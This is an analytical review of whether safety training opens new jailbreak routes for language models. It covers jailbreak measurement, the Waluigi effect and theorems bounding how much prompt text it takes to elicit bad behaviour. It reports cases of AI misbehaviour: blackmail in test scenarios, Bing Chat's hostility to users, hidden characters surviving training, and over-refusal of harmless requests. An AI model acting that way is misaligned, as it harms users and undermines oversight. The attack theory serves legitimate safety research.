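# Unintended side effects of ethical guardrails: when safety training creates new routes for jailbreaking language models

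## What safety training does, and what would count as a side effect

Safety training makes a language model refuse harmful requests or act on stated values. A jailbreak is an input that gets a safety-trained model to do what its developers trained it not to do. The usual explanation for jailbreaks is that safety training misses some situations. Some researchers argue that the training also helps attackers, because a model that represents forbidden behaviour precisely may be easier to steer towards it. One version of this view is the Waluigi effect, the conjecture that training a model to have a property makes the opposite property easier to elicit.

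### From text predictor to assistant

A chatbot begins as a base model, a language model trained only to predict text. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) describes this training at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. The model receives the opening of a book, a news article, a piece of code or a forum thread, and training adjusts its parameters until it predicts well what comes next. Developers can get answers from a base model by formatting the input as a dialogue and letting the model continue the assistant's part. One set-up from 2021 placed fourteen sample conversations with a helpful assistant before the real question. This works acceptably, but the model responds to a harmful request with whatever continuation is probable in that kind of document, which may be compliance, a refusal or gibberish.

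Further training makes the model produce the helpful continuation more reliably. In the simplest form, people write good answers to a range of requests, and training makes the model more likely to produce similar answers. Reinforcement learning from human feedback adds ratings. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) describes a method in which human raters compare replies to the same request, and a second model, the reward model, learns from those comparisons to score replies as the raters would. Reinforcement learning then trains the language model to produce replies that score highly. The raters preferred the output of a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained this way to that of the 175-billion-parameter base model, GPT-3. If raters also prefer a refusal over a recipe for poison, the reward model will score such refusals highly, and the language model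 will learn to produce them.

When a model is trained on written principles, it does part of the rating itself. Anthropic calls its principles a constitution. According to Fortune (2026), the core of the method is that the model critiques and revises its own replies against this text during training. Anthropic says Claude also uses the constitution to write training conversations and rank possible replies. Revision made a large difference in *Teaching Claude Why*, in which Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) tested models in fictional scenarios that offered a chance to blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame somebody for a crime. A model trained on fully revised replies misbehaved in about 1% of cases, compared with 19% when the final revision was left out.

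Developers usually teach a model to follow instructions and to refuse harmful ones in the same stage of training, so when the finished assistant behaves differently from its base model, safety training is only one possible cause.

### Refusals, jailbreaks and how researchers count them

Over-refusal, in which a model declines harmless requests, is a familiar side effect of safety training. *Beyond Safe Data* (2026) gives two examples from a model called SafeLM. It declined to use a Shakespearean style for a trip to Japan, calling it inappropriate, and declined to design a nappy advertisement, replying that it would not help with children's products. Over-refusal makes a model less useful, but it does not by itself give an attacker a way to jailbreak the model.

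Jailbreaks are usually measured by their attack success rate, the share of harmful requests that the attack gets the model to fulfil. A judge, which can be a person or a program, decides what counts as fulfilling a request. According to *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (Mu, 2026), many early studies counted any reply that did not open with a stock refusal phrase as a success, so a rambling non-answer scored as a jailbreak. Most judges are now language models, and they apply different definitions of success. Some assess how specific and convincing the harmful content is, while others accept incomplete or fictionalised help.

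Judge errors feed straight into the result. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, give the relation for a single attempt per request. Write α for the true success rate, TPR for the share of real successes that the judge catches, and FPR for the share of failures that it wrongly flags as successes. Then on average:

observed rate = TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α)

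In their example, two systems both have a true rate of 50%, and the judge is right 80% of the time on each. Its mistakes are mostly misses on one system and mostly false alarms on the other, so the observed rates are 46% and 60%. An evaluation would rank one system as clearly safer even though the two are equally safe.

Real judges can disagree by far more than that. In *Escaping Alignment*, Biroli (2026) ran two judges over the same replies. One flagged 4.4% of them as unsafe and the other flagged 0.3%. A blind human audit confirmed 14% of the first judge's flags and 79% of the second's.

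Studies disagree about how bad the problem is in general. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compared automated judges with 6,642 human-verified labels and found them only slightly better than chance on average. Mu compared six judges on two other human-labelled sets and found that the best agreed with people more than 90% of the time. The HarmBench classifier, which appears in both studies, scored 88% on one of Mu's sets and as low as 45% on some replies in *A Coin Flip for Safety*. Much of the difference probably comes from which replies the humans saw. The labellers for *A Coin Flip for Safety* read only replies that another automated judge had already flagged as harmful. This excluded the easy refusals and made the judges look worse than they would on ordinary traffic. But attack success rates count flagged replies, and in one of the paper's comparisons, the attack with the highest reported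 rate had the lowest once the researchers corrected for false flags.

Repetition also inflates success rates. If a request succeeds 1% of the time, 392 tries will produce at least one success about 98% of the time (1 − 0.99³⁹²). Chouldechova and colleagues sent plain harmful requests to Llama 2 7B Chat, an older model from Meta, 50 times each with sampling set to be highly random, and got at least one flagged reply for 83% of the requests. In an earlier study, the best of 17 jailbreak methods had a reported success rate of 88% on that model, but that study used a different judge, so the figures are only roughly comparable.

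All this strongly affects comparisons of a model before and after safety training. A base model tends to repeat the question or drift off topic, while a trained one produces fluent refusals and hedged, partial answers. There is little reason to expect a judge to make the same mistakes on both.

### Leftover gaps, new routes and the net effect

People tend to conflate three claims about safety training. The first is that it leaves some weaknesses in place. The second is that it opens new routes to harmful output, which would work less well, or not at all, without the training. The third concerns its net effect on a model's vulnerability, counting both the routes it closes and those it opens.

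No one seriously disputes that safety training leaves gaps. *Jailbroken* (2023) gave an early explanation called mismatched generalization. A model's abilities come from vast amounts of text and reach further than its safety training does. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) tests this idea by combining attack techniques that a model can resist one at a time. Kutasov and colleagues give a developer's account of such a gap. Nearly all of the safety training for Anthropic's Claude 4 models consisted of chat without software tools. When placed in a story where it could act through tools, the model sometimes resorted to blackmail. The researchers attribute this to the model falling back on what it had learned in pretraining about how an AI in such a story behaves.

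Frontier models refuse virtually every direct request for help with a crime. But *Revisiting Frontier LLMs’ Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics*, from the research organisation FAR.AI, reports that many of the models tested in August 2025 readily agreed to persuade somebody else to commit a crime.

None of this shows a new route. *HauntAttack* (2025) compares reasoning models from the DeepSeek-R1 family with versions that had gone through extra safety training. On the 8-billion-parameter model, the success rates of two older attacks fell from 92% and 25% to zero. A third attack, which embeds a harmful aim in a reasoning problem and relies on the model's readiness to work through it, still succeeded in 11% to 44% of cases, depending on the model and the type of problem. That is a serious weakness, but the same attack had succeeded in 82% to 90% of cases before the training, so the training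 narrowed this route without closing it. Even a high success rate on the finished model is not enough to establish that training created a new route, because the weakness may have existed before.

*Jailbroken* identifies a second cause of failure, competing objectives, that is harder to classify. Training rewards a model both for following harmless-looking instructions and for refusing harmful requests, and an attacker can set one against the other. An attacker has much less to exploit this way in a base model, which has not been trained to follow instructions. Helpfulness training therefore opened this route, and whether that counts as a side effect of *safety* training depends on whether the term includes helpfulness training.

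A new jailbreaking route does not by itself show whether safety training makes attacks more or less successful overall. In a hypothetical example with invented numbers, safety training lowers the success rate of three attacks and raises that of a fourth, which relies on the model's own values. Two populations of attackers use the four attacks in different proportions, so the net effect can differ between them.

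| Invented attack | Success before training | Success after training | Share of casual attackers | Share of specialists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain request | 90% | 5% | 80% | 10% |
| Role-play | 80% | 30% | 10% | 5% |
| Request in cipher | 60% | 40% | 5% | 5% |
| Appeal to the model's values | 20% | 50% | 5% | 80% |

The total success rate is the average of the success rates for each attack, weighted by the share of attackers who use it. It falls from 84% to 11.5% for the casual attackers and rises from 32% to 44% for the specialists. The model and its training are the same in both columns, so whether the total rises or falls depends entirely on who is attacking.

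The specialists are an unusual group, though, because nobody would bother appealing to the untrained model's values when a plain request works 90% of the time. If every attacker instead picks the best attack available, training cuts the success rate from 90% to 50%, even though they all now use the new route. For attackers who adapt like this, a new route makes matters worse only if it works more often than the best attack did before training.

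### The baseline problem

The claim that safety training makes a model easier to jailbreak is almost impossible to support if the comparison is with a base model. A base model has little or no guardrail to break and mostly just supplies the content requested. Biroli found "essentially no barrier" in the one he tested. By the definition above, a base model cannot even be jailbroken. People who make the claim usually have some other comparison in mind, but often do not say which.

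Base models also refuse harmful requests, at a rate that depends on the prompt, so the baseline is not fixed. In *Base LLMs refuse too*, Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024) put 100 harmful requests to three base models, which refused 48% on average, against 90% for the chat versions. Two of the three appeared after ChatGPT, so their pretraining text may have contained chatbot refusals. In a further check, reported in the discussion below the post, an older base model, Pythia 12B, refused 13% of harmful requests in a bare dialogue format and 100% when the prompt opened with a line about a helpful and polite assistant. Many of those refusals were what the discussion calls incompetent, meaning that the model said it didn't understand or wasn't able to help. A tally of refusal phrases would count them as safety.

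Some developers now build safety into pretraining. In *Beyond Safe Data*, adding regular safety reflections to the pretraining text cut the attack success rate on a base model from 9.9% to 2.9%, and a variant of the method cut it to 1.0%, before any training on example replies. A base model may therefore already have guardrails, and a comparison that assumes it has none will understate the effect of safety training.

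At least four comparisons are possible, and they answer different questions:

- The same attack on the base model. This is the natural test for a new route, but a base model may fail at an attack merely because it follows instructions badly.
- A plain request to the base model. This asks whether an attacker is worse off than if the developer had done no safety training at all.
- The same attack on a model trained to follow instructions but not to refuse. This isolates safety training best, though outside researchers can seldom get a matched pair of models.
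- The same attack on a version with less safety training. This fits the claim that *more* training makes a model easier to turn, and that claim could be true even if every trained version were safer than the base model.

### What different kinds of evidence can show

Arguments about the characters a model has learned to imitate, such as the Waluigi effect, can offer a mechanism and some predictions, but no measurements. Theorems about prompting can prove that some input leads to a given behaviour, but they apply to real models only as far as their assumptions about the distribution of the model's good and bad text hold. Experiments on model internals can find a structure that separates refusing from complying and test the effect of reversing it. To establish a new jailbreaking route, these experiments must also show that safety training created the structure or made it easier to exploit.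 Many of them require access to the model's weights, which ordinary users of commercial chatbots don't have.

Comparisons across models can show whether those that recognise harm better are also vulnerable to more attacks. But the models also differ in size, developer and training data, so a correlation is weak evidence of cause. Attack experiments can show that an attack built on a model's values or its visible safety reasoning works. They can be evidence that safety training created a new route only if someone runs the same attack on a model with less safety training. Pairs of prompts that differ in only one respect can show that protection is uneven, but this may mean only that training covered one prompt and not the other.

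Training experiments are the best test of cause because they change the training and hold everything else fixed, but they usually use small models and training data that no developer would use in practice. Finding the net effect requires measuring a model's total resistance to jailbreaks before and after safety training, and the result applies only to the attacks tested and the weight given to each.

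## The argument from characters: the Waluigi effect

Cleo Nardo described the Waluigi effect in March 2023 in *The Waluigi Effect (mega-post)*, published on LessWrong, an internet forum that hosts much of the debate on AI risk. Nardo argues that training a model to have one personality makes the opposite personality easier to elicit. The name comes from Nintendo's Mario games, in which Luigi has an evil counterpart called Waluigi. The forum's short reference entry, *Waluigi Effect* (Byrnes, 2023), gives a weaker definition, that users can easily prompt a model to switch to the opposite personality. That could be true of a model that was just as easy to switch before its training, or easier, so only Nardo's definition implies that training creates a new route for jailbreaking.

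### A model as a mixture of characters

Nardo's argument builds on simulator theory, which treats a language model as an imitator of whatever process produced the text in front of it. The internet contains text by chess players, advertisers, novelists and trolls. To predict what comes next, a model has to pick up from the opening what kind of writer or character is speaking, and usually the opening fits several. Its prediction is then a weighted average over all of them:

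P(next line | text so far) = Σ P(character | text so far) × P(next line | character, text so far)

Each new line changes the weights, roughly by Bayes' rule. Each character's weight is multiplied by the probability that the character would have produced the line, and the weights are then rescaled to add up to one. Characters who would never have produced the line end up with a weight of zero.

On this view, a description of the assistant is just evidence about what kind of text the prompt is, and it can backfire. A prompt that introduces a smart, honest assistant tends to improve the answers, because people introduced that way on the internet tend to answer correctly. Nardo thinks a prompt that gives the assistant an IQ of 9000 would produce worse answers. Nobody in a factual text has an IQ of 9000, so the model becomes more likely to continue the prompt as bad fiction, in which supposed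 geniuses blunder whenever it suits the plot. Adding that the story is true doesn't help, since that claim is also just text. As one commenter complained, Nardo asserted all this without testing it.

### Why the opposite might be close at hand

Nardo's running example is a prompt in which a chatbot called Bob agrees that croissants are terrible and praises the full English breakfast. A reader of a novel that opened this way might suspect that Bob loves croissants and is hiding it from a tyrannical government. Bob's lines fit both a sincere croissant-hater and a disguised croissant-lover, so a language model assigns some probability to each. Nardo calls the sincere character a luigi and the disguised one a waluigi, and gives three explanations for the waluigi's presence.

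One explanation for the Waluigi effect is that rules appear in texts where people break them. A forum rule against discussing pink elephants suggests that members have been discussing them, and a law against motorbike gangs suggests that such gangs exist. A model that learns this pattern could extend it to rules it has never seen, including a developer's. This is plausible for rules that a developer writes into a prompt. It is less clear for training on human ratings, which changes the model's parameters without showing it any rules. It would apply more directly to methods like Anthropic's, which show the model its principles during training.

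Nardo also argues from the amount of information needed to specify a character. A character consists of traits, such as politeness or honesty, each with a sign and a strength. The traits are complicated concepts, but each sign is a single bit. Developers do a lot of work to pick out a polite, honest, harmless assistant from everything a model could imitate. Specifying its opposite from scratch would take as much work, but once the assistant is in place, somebody only has to flip the signs. Nardo first puts this in terms of Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces a thing, and then says the relevant measure is how improbable the character is to the model. For example, using invented numbers, suppose the assistant and its opposite each have a prior probability of one in a million, so that locating either takes about 20 bits. If flipping the signs takes three more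 bits, the opposite character's probability rises to one in eight once the assistant is in place.

A commenter objected that the size of this saving depends on the code used to describe a character, and that a language model can already name most characters in a few tokens (the word fragments that a model reads). In the commenter's example, naming a well-known starship captain took two tokens and making him evil took one more, so reversing his traits took half as many tokens as specifying them. The saving is smaller still for plain traits. A base model has already read about many kind and unkind people, so teaching it to be kind hardly makes unkindness any easier to elicit. If the argument works, it works for elaborate characters that the pretraining text did not already contain.

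The remaining explanation comes from the study of plots, in which stories pair heroes with antagonists who are often their opposites. In *101 Dalmatians*, a couple who love dogs and want a family meet Cruella de Vil, who hates dogs and wants fur. A model trained on thousands of such stories will assign a higher probability to a character like Cruella once the couple has appeared. But Cruella is a separate character, and the couple do not turn into her. A commenter argued that an assistant who is opposing a villain in the story becomes less likely to turn into one. Nardo's argument depends on a much rarer trope, the hero who was evil all along.

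### What the jailbreaks show

Nardo argues that jailbreaking draws out a badly behaved character already in the mixture, and that people are wrong to imagine a well-behaved character being tricked or coerced. On this view, the attacker only has to treat the chatbot the way fiction treats such characters. Such an attack relies on the model's tendency to continue a genre. Nardo wrote one, reported that it worked, and offered this as good evidence for the theory.

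One reader reran the attack on ChatGPT and got a single forbidden answer, with a warning, and then a refusal when the story continued. Nardo replied that the reader's continuation was not enough like real fiction. That may be right, but an explanation that depends on how closely a prompt resembles fan fiction can fit almost any result.

A working role-play attack on a trained model does not show that the training made the attack easier. Another commenter called Nardo's framing bizarre, arguing that OpenAI had made mean behaviour harder to elicit, though not impossible, and that the successes attracted attention because they had become rare. A further reply noted a confounder: more capable models can understand stranger prompts, so stranger jailbreaks may work on them whether or not safety training contributes. Several readers asked for a comparison of trained models with raw ones, which the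 post does not contain, and one wanted Nardo to register predictions first and then test the models blind.

### The collapse conjecture and Bing

Nardo also conjectured, more tentatively, that once a model falls into the bad character, it does not leave. A disguised villain can say anything a sincere assistant would say, so polite replies never rule out the villain. But a sincere assistant would never declare support for the opposing side, so a single reply that does so permanently rules out the sincere character. Since every turn has some chance of producing such a reply, Nardo concluded that the waluigi will eventually take over if the conversation is long enough.

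The evidence came from Bing Chat, a Microsoft chatbot launched in February 2023 and also known to users as Sydney. Hubinger's *Bing Chat is blatantly, aggressively misaligned* (2023) collected screenshots of it being hostile to users, including one in which it said, "My rules are more important than not harming you". The conversation that Nardo singles out began with a user asking where the new *Avatar* film was showing. As the programmer Simon Willison recounts, Bing answered that the film would come out in December 2022, then gave the current date as 12 February 2023. It then insisted that the year was 2022, suggested that the user's phone had a virus, and complained, "You have not been a good user". Nardo observed that in such transcripts the chatbot switches from polite to rude but never back.

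But Hubinger was collecting bad conversations, so the list cannot show how often conversations went bad or recovered. In the *Avatar* exchange, the user never tried to steer the chatbot back. A commenter on Nardo's post described other Bing conversations that drifted back to stock apologies, and the user had to coax the hostile persona out again. ChatGPT recovered faster, usually returning to its normal manner right after a jailbroken reply.

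Nardo answered that ChatGPT's training had given it internal circuits for detecting naughty questions and breaking character, and asked how anyone could know that the polite refusal came from a luigi and not a waluigi in disguise. A respondent asked what evidence there was for such circuits, and put the chance that the refusal was sincere at around 90%. If rude and polite replies can both count as the waluigi's, transcripts can't test the conjecture.

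It is also doubtful whether Bing had the training that Nardo blames. In the comments on Hubinger's post, the writer Gwern Branwen argued that Sydney was an early GPT-4 model that Microsoft had hurriedly tuned on sample dialogues, without reinforcement learning from human feedback. Microsoft's public description of the work did not seem to mention that method. The Wall Street Journal later reported that OpenAI had warned Microsoft before the launch. According to Digital Trends' *Microsoft may have ignored warnings about Bing Chat’s unhinged responses*, the warning concerned "inaccurate or bizarre" replies. Branwen took the report as confirmation. A later journalistic account based on Microsoft sources says that the model did receive this training, so the matter is not settled.

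If Branwen is right, Bing is poor evidence for the Waluigi effect and may even count against it, because ChatGPT, which had certainly been through the training, behaved much better. Bing could still illustrate the mixture of characters, since it had rules in its prompt and some tuning to follow them. But evidence that more safety training makes the opposite character easier to reach would have to show a heavily trained model behaving worse than a lightly trained one, and on Branwen's account the more heavily trained model behaved better.

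### Testing the conjecture with Bayes' rule

The collapse argument contains a mathematical mistake, which several replies pointed out. Suppose that a model starts with 90% of its weight on a sincere character and 10% on a disguised one, and that the disguised character reveals itself in 5% of turns. The sincere character never does anything rude. After *n* polite turns, Bayes' rule gives

disguised share = 0.1 × 0.95ⁿ / (0.9 + 0.1 × 0.95ⁿ)

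After ten polite turns, the probability of the disguised character is 0.060 / 0.960, or about 6%. No single polite turn rules out the disguised character, but a long run of them is much more likely to come from the sincere character.

If the model generates the conversation by sampling from its own mixture, the chance of a rude turn is 5% of the disguised share at that moment. This chance starts at 0.5% and falls with the share. The probability that the first *n* turns are all polite is 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.95ⁿ, which never drops below 90%, so the chance of ever collapsing cannot exceed the initial 10%. Nardo treats the risk per turn as constant, which would make collapse practically certain eventually.

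| Turns | Disguised share if all were polite | Chance of collapse so far | Chance if the risk stayed at 0.5% per turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 6.2% | 4.0% | 4.9% |
| 50 | 0.8% | 9.2% | 22% |
| 100 | 0.07% | 9.9% | 39% |
| 1,000 | almost 0 | 10% | 99% |

Nardo accepted the correction and called the original argument "sloppy". The conjecture needs the extra assumption that old evidence disappears. A language model reads only a limited stretch of text, its context window, and once a conversation outgrows the window, the earliest turns drop out. Nardo's *Remarks 1–18 on GPT (compressed)* (2023) builds a toy model on this basis. It has a friendly token, an unfriendly token, and a disguised character that stays openly unfriendly as long as an unfriendly token remains in the window. In the long run, the toy model outputs only unfriendly tokens.

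The same change to the worked example shows how strongly the risk of collapse depends on the length of the window. If the model sees only the last ten turns, the disguised share cannot fall below 6.2%, and the risk stays at about 0.3% per turn. Collapse then takes about 320 turns on average and has about a 96% chance of happening within 1,000 turns. With a window of 100 turns, it takes around 30,000 turns on average. In 2023, a commenter doubted that windows were short enough for this to explain much, and Bing went wrong within a handful of messages.

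The assumption that the character never goes back matters just as much. Suppose a model with the ten-turn window becomes bad in 0.3% of turns, as above, but a bad character reforms in 5% of turns. In a simple two-state version, the model would spend only about 6% of its time in the bad state. Fiction has plenty of villains who reform and rogues who were decent all along. Nardo replied that the model probably gives such double agents little weight, and that they would give away forbidden information anyway. In the later post, Nardo also conceded that waluigis are neither the only states that trap a model nor the most likely. Endless repetition of a few words is more common.

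None of this protects a model from an attacker. The 10% limit holds when the model writes every line itself, but an attacker can choose lines that fit the disguised character better. A message that is 20 times more probable in a story about the disguised character than otherwise would raise that character's share from 10% to about 69% in one step. Behavior Expectation Bounds, a set of theorems about prompting, covers this case. For jailbreaks, whether safety training increases the initial weight on the disguised character therefore matters more than whether the model collapses unaided.

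### Does training reward the hidden character?

Nardo argued that reinforcement learning from human feedback cannot remove the waluigi and may make matters worse. A disguised character behaves well while the raters are watching, so it earns the same ratings as a sincere one and survives training.

A commenter pointed out that the hidden character doesn't gain on the sincere one just by earning the same ratings. Training would have to strengthen the hidden character more, and Nardo had not said how. By the same reasoning, training should also preserve characters who behave perfectly and then start ranting about toaster ovens, and nobody worries about those. Other replies noted that a character who sometimes slips gets a low rating for each slip, so training should reduce its weight roughly in proportion. Raters always reward the more polite of the replies they compare, and it is hard to see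 how that would make a model more inclined to be rude.

Nardo cited experiments by Perez and colleagues that seemed to show more deceptive behaviour after such training, and compared this to killing the badly behaved members of a population while the others watch and learn to hide. The commenter objected that training adjusts a single set of parameters, and that there are no other characters to watch.

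Nardo's second answer was that characters who slip at random are already gone, and that those left wait for a particular trigger phrase. This is consistent, but it undercuts the collapse conjecture and leaves only a claim about jailbreaks. In the worked example, the 5% chance of slipping becomes zero. Polite turns are then no evidence either way, so the disguised share stays at 10%, but the character never reveals itself without a trigger.

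One commenter proposed a mechanism by which training might create a waluigi. Suppose that a circuit inside the model produces good behaviour whenever some internal quantity is positive, as it always is during training. Training will strengthen the circuit without testing it on negative values. An attacker who found an input that made the quantity negative might get the reverse behaviour at full strength. That would be a new route in the strict sense, because the training built the circuit. The commenter had confirmed some pieces of this. An agent trained to balance a pole became incompetent when an extra input moved far from its training value, and the right prompt could flip the sign of certain neurons in GPT-2, a small early language model. As another reader pointed out, incompetence is the absence of a skill rather than its opposite. The commenter agreed to look for a full example.

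One commenter's example in the replies shows how Nardo could be right about the hidden character and wrong about vulnerability. In it, a model starts with its weight split equally among a sincere character, a disguised bad one and an openly bad one, named Bowser after another Mario villain. Training removes Bowser and leaves the other two equally weighted. The disguised character's share rises from a third to a half, so an attack aimed at it may work better, but the combined share of bad characters falls from two thirds to a half.

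The mixture has probably changed since 2023. In a reply, one commenter predicted that most of the problem would go away once models had trained on enough conversations with helpful assistants, because they would learn that these conversations are a separate genre that doesn't follow the conventions of fiction. The same commenter was annoyed that the training text now also contained Sydney.

### A formal model

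Lee, Kondor and Ngo (2026), in *Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks*, turned the effect into a theorem. They describe a model at a single step as a probability distribution P over a finite set of outcomes, such as the possible next tokens. P is made up of components P₁ to Pₙ, with weights β₁ to βₙ that add up to one. Nardo's characters combine by averaging, but these combine by multiplication:

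P(o) = (1/Z) × P₁(o)^β₁ × … × Pₙ(o)^βₙ

Z is a constant that makes the probabilities add up to one. If two equally weighted components give a hostile reply probabilities of 1% and 81%, averaging yields 41% and multiplication yields 17%, because a very low probability from one component greatly lowers the combined probability. Multiplication suits neural networks because their last layer adds up scores before converting them to probabilities, and adding scores amounts to multiplying probabilities. Lee and colleagues also want combinations that leave every component better off, as measured by the log-probabilities that component assigns to outcomes. They prove that averaging can never achieve this, and that multiplication can if there are at least three outcomes.

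Each component has a profile, vᵢ(o), which is log Pᵢ(o) minus its average under P. The overlap of two profiles is the sum of P(o) × vᵢ(o) × vⱼ(o) over all outcomes, and the length of a profile, ‖v‖, is the square root of its overlap with itself. A component opposes Luigi if its profile has a negative overlap with Luigi's. The crucial assumption is that training changes the model only slightly, so that log(P′/P) has a length of at most ε, where P′ is the new distribution. Developers often penalise a model for drifting far from its starting point during fine-tuning. A combination that benefits every component still does so under small enough changes.

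Now raise Luigi's weight by δ. Alone, this would shift the model by δ‖v‖ in Luigi's direction. If ε is smaller than that, something has to cancel the difference. Leaving out a small remainder, the theorem says:

(weight gained by opposed components × size of their overlap) ≥ δ‖v‖² − ε‖v‖ − (weight lost by friendly components × their overlap)

When ‖v‖ = 1, δ = 0.10 and ε = 0.02, an opposed component with an overlap of −0.5 must gain at least 0.16 in weight if no friendly component loses any.

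Lee and colleagues conclude from a special case that Waluigi's weight must rise. The case has one opposed component, and none of the others loses weight. But the weights must add up to one, so if Luigi gains 0.10, the opposed component must lose weight, which contradicts the conclusion. Letting components with no overlap give up the weight, 0.26 in the example, repairs the result. But the cancellation can also come from a near-copy of Luigi. If the model contains one, moving weight from the copy to the original changes almost nothing, and no opposed component has to grow.

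The small-change assumption is a more serious limitation. Safety training is meant to change behaviour a great deal. Cutting the probability of a harmful reply from 50% to 5% is a change of about 1.7 on the paper's measure, far outside the range of an approximation for changes near zero. When the assumption does hold, the model's output has barely changed, so the opposite behaviour is hardly more likely than before. The argument for easier jailbreaks also requires that a prompt can then bring out the heavier component more easily, and the theorem does not cover prompts. It has no bearing on the collapse conjecture either, because it treats only a single step. Lee and colleagues present the analysis as a theoretical baseline and use "Luigi" and "Waluigi" as loose names for components that need not match anything identifiable in a trained network.

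Their other theorem supports eliciting Waluigi in order to suppress it. When a developer wants to make a set of bad outcomes less likely, small changes can only push the model in directions that its components' profiles provide. The largest achievable reduction is ε times the part of the target that those directions cover. Eliciting Waluigi adds a direction. If the existing directions cover a length of 0.3 and the new one adds 0.4 at right angles to them, together they cover 0.5, by Pythagoras' theorem. With ε = 0.1, the achievable reduction grows from three percentage points to five.

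The geometry is sound, but any new direction that correlates with the bad outcomes helps equally, including one that points towards good behaviour. The comparison also ignores that eliciting Waluigi changes the model and might make it worse for a time. Finally, the proof requires the new direction to lie outside those the model already has, so if Waluigi is already in the mixture, as Nardo believes, eliciting it adds no new direction.

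## Theorems about prompting: why a rarer behaviour can be easier to reach

*Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models* (Wolf, Avnery and colleagues, 2023) calculates how much text an attacker has to write to make a model behave badly. Its framework, Behavior Expectation Bounds, treats a model as a mixture of characters, as the Waluigi effect does, but defines the mixture precisely enough to prove theorems. The framework also shows how safety training could make a behaviour rarer but easier to reach.

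### A score, a mixture and a distance

The framework considers one kind of behaviour at a time, such as politeness, and assumes that every sentence has a true score between −1 (very bad) and +1 (very good). A model's score is the average over the sentences it might produce next, so it depends on the prompt. An attack works if the prompt lowers this average to a chosen negative value, γ, or very close to it.

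The model is a mixture of an ill-behaved part, P₋, and a well-behaved part, P₊:

P(text) = α × P₋(text) + (1 − α) × P₊(text)

Here α is the weight of the ill-behaved part before any prompt. The formula applies to whole stretches of text. The ill-behaved part must have an average score of γ or lower after every possible prompt.

The distinguishability, β, is a lower bound on how far apart the two parts stay. The gap is measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two distributions differ. Here it is the average, over every sentence P₋ might write next, of the logarithm of the ratio of that sentence's probability under P₋ to its probability under P₊. The parts are β-distinguishable if this average stays above β however much text P₋ has already written. With β = 4, a typical ill-behaved sentence is at least e⁴, or about 55, times more probable under P₋ than under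 P₊.

### Theorem 1 and its proof

Under Theorem 1, for any small positive ε, some prompt brings the model's average score below γ + ε, and its length in sentences is

(1/β) × (log 1/α + log 1/ε + log 4)

The logarithms are natural. Because α appears only inside a logarithm, making the bad behaviour a thousand times rarer adds 6.9/β sentences, which is fewer than two if β = 4. Wolf and colleagues suggest that limiting prompt length could in theory protect a well-trained model, but the limit would have to be tight. With β = 4 and ε = 0.1, α would have to fall below about e⁻³⁹⁶ for the theorem to stop guaranteeing an attack within 100 sentences.

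The proof applies Bayes' rule repeatedly. After a prompt s, the odds in favour of the ill-behaved part are

α/(1 − α) × P₋(s)/P₊(s)

Suppose the prompt is sampled from P₋. By the definition of β, each sentence adds more than β, on average, to the logarithm of the second ratio. The average total increase after n sentences therefore exceeds βn, and at least one prompt must match or exceed that average. For that prompt, the odds grow by a factor of more than e^(βn). A small α only lowers the starting odds.

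The last step relates the odds to the model's behaviour. Wolf and colleagues prove that the whole model's score differs from that of P₋ alone by at most 2 × (1 − α)/α × P₊(s)/P₋(s). This difference is smaller than ε if the prompt is long enough to bring P₊(s)/P₋(s) below αε/4, and solving that condition for n gives the formula.

This guarantees only that at least one suitable prompt exists. A further theorem shows that most sufficiently long prompts sampled from P₋ work, provided the log ratio does not vary too much between prompts. With the researchers' estimates for one behaviour in Llama 2, five sentences would be enough for at least nine in ten prompts to work.

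### Protective prompts, conversations and choosing the best reply

Developers often put a system prompt before the user's text to tell the model to behave well. In the framework, this prompt is evidence for P₊ that the attacker has to outweigh. The prompt length sufficient for an attack therefore grows roughly in proportion to the length of the system prompt. With the Llama 2 estimates and a 90% guarantee, a ten-sentence system prompt adds about 20 sentences to the bound.

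In a conversation, the model's own replies also count as evidence. If a user asks for a racist statement and the model refuses, the refusal stays in the text and makes further refusals more likely, so the attacker needs extra text to offset every good reply. This agrees with the corrected version of Nardo's collapse argument.

A developer can also sample *n* replies and show the user only the best one, so a bad reply gets through only if all *n* are bad. This adds just (log n)/β to the bound. With β = 20, choosing the best of 100 replies adds about a quarter of a sentence.

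All these theorems apply to base models as well as trained ones. By themselves, they show that safety training leaves a gap unless it removes the ill-behaved part entirely. Training creates a new route only if it changes β.

### How training can pull both ways

If safety training only moved weight from P₋ to P₊, α would fall, β would stay the same and the sufficient prompt would get longer. But training may also change P₊ itself. Suppose an insult has a probability of 1 in 100 under P₋ and 1 in 1,000 under P₊. Including it in the prompt then multiplies the odds of the ill-behaved part by 10. If training cuts the probability under P₊ to 1 in a million, the same insult multiplies the odds by 10,000 and almost rules out the well-behaved part.

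The values below are illustrative, with ε = 0.1.

| Model | α | β | Sufficient prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.1 | 4 | 1.5 sentences |
| After training, if both change | e⁻²⁰ | 20 | 1.2 sentences |
| After training, if only α changes | e⁻²⁰ | 4 | 5.9 sentences |

In the second row, the ill-behaved part has shrunk from a tenth of the mixture to about two parts in a billion, yet the bound is slightly shorter. If β had stayed at 4, the attacker would have needed about four times as much text as before training.

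The reversal takes a large increase in β, though. The expression in brackets in Theorem 1 rises from 6.0 to 23.7, so β has to rise by nearly the same factor, to about 15.8, to keep the bound where it was. The attacker's advantage in the example is also tiny, since prompts come in whole sentences and 1.5 and 1.2 sentences both round up to two. A user who types nothing adversarial is about 50 million times less likely to encounter the ill-behaved part.

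### The Llama 2 measurements

There is no natural way to extract P₋ from a real model, so Wolf and colleagues approximated it by fine-tuning Llama 2 13B Chat on statements showing the bad side of a trait until it produced similar statements itself. They did this for two behaviours, labelled "agreeableness" and "anti-immigration" in an existing test set.

One experiment compared the stand-in with the ordinary chat model, which served as P₊. The divergence for agreeableness stayed above about 20 as the prompt grew, which gives β ≈ 20. The figure for anti-immigration was a little over half that.

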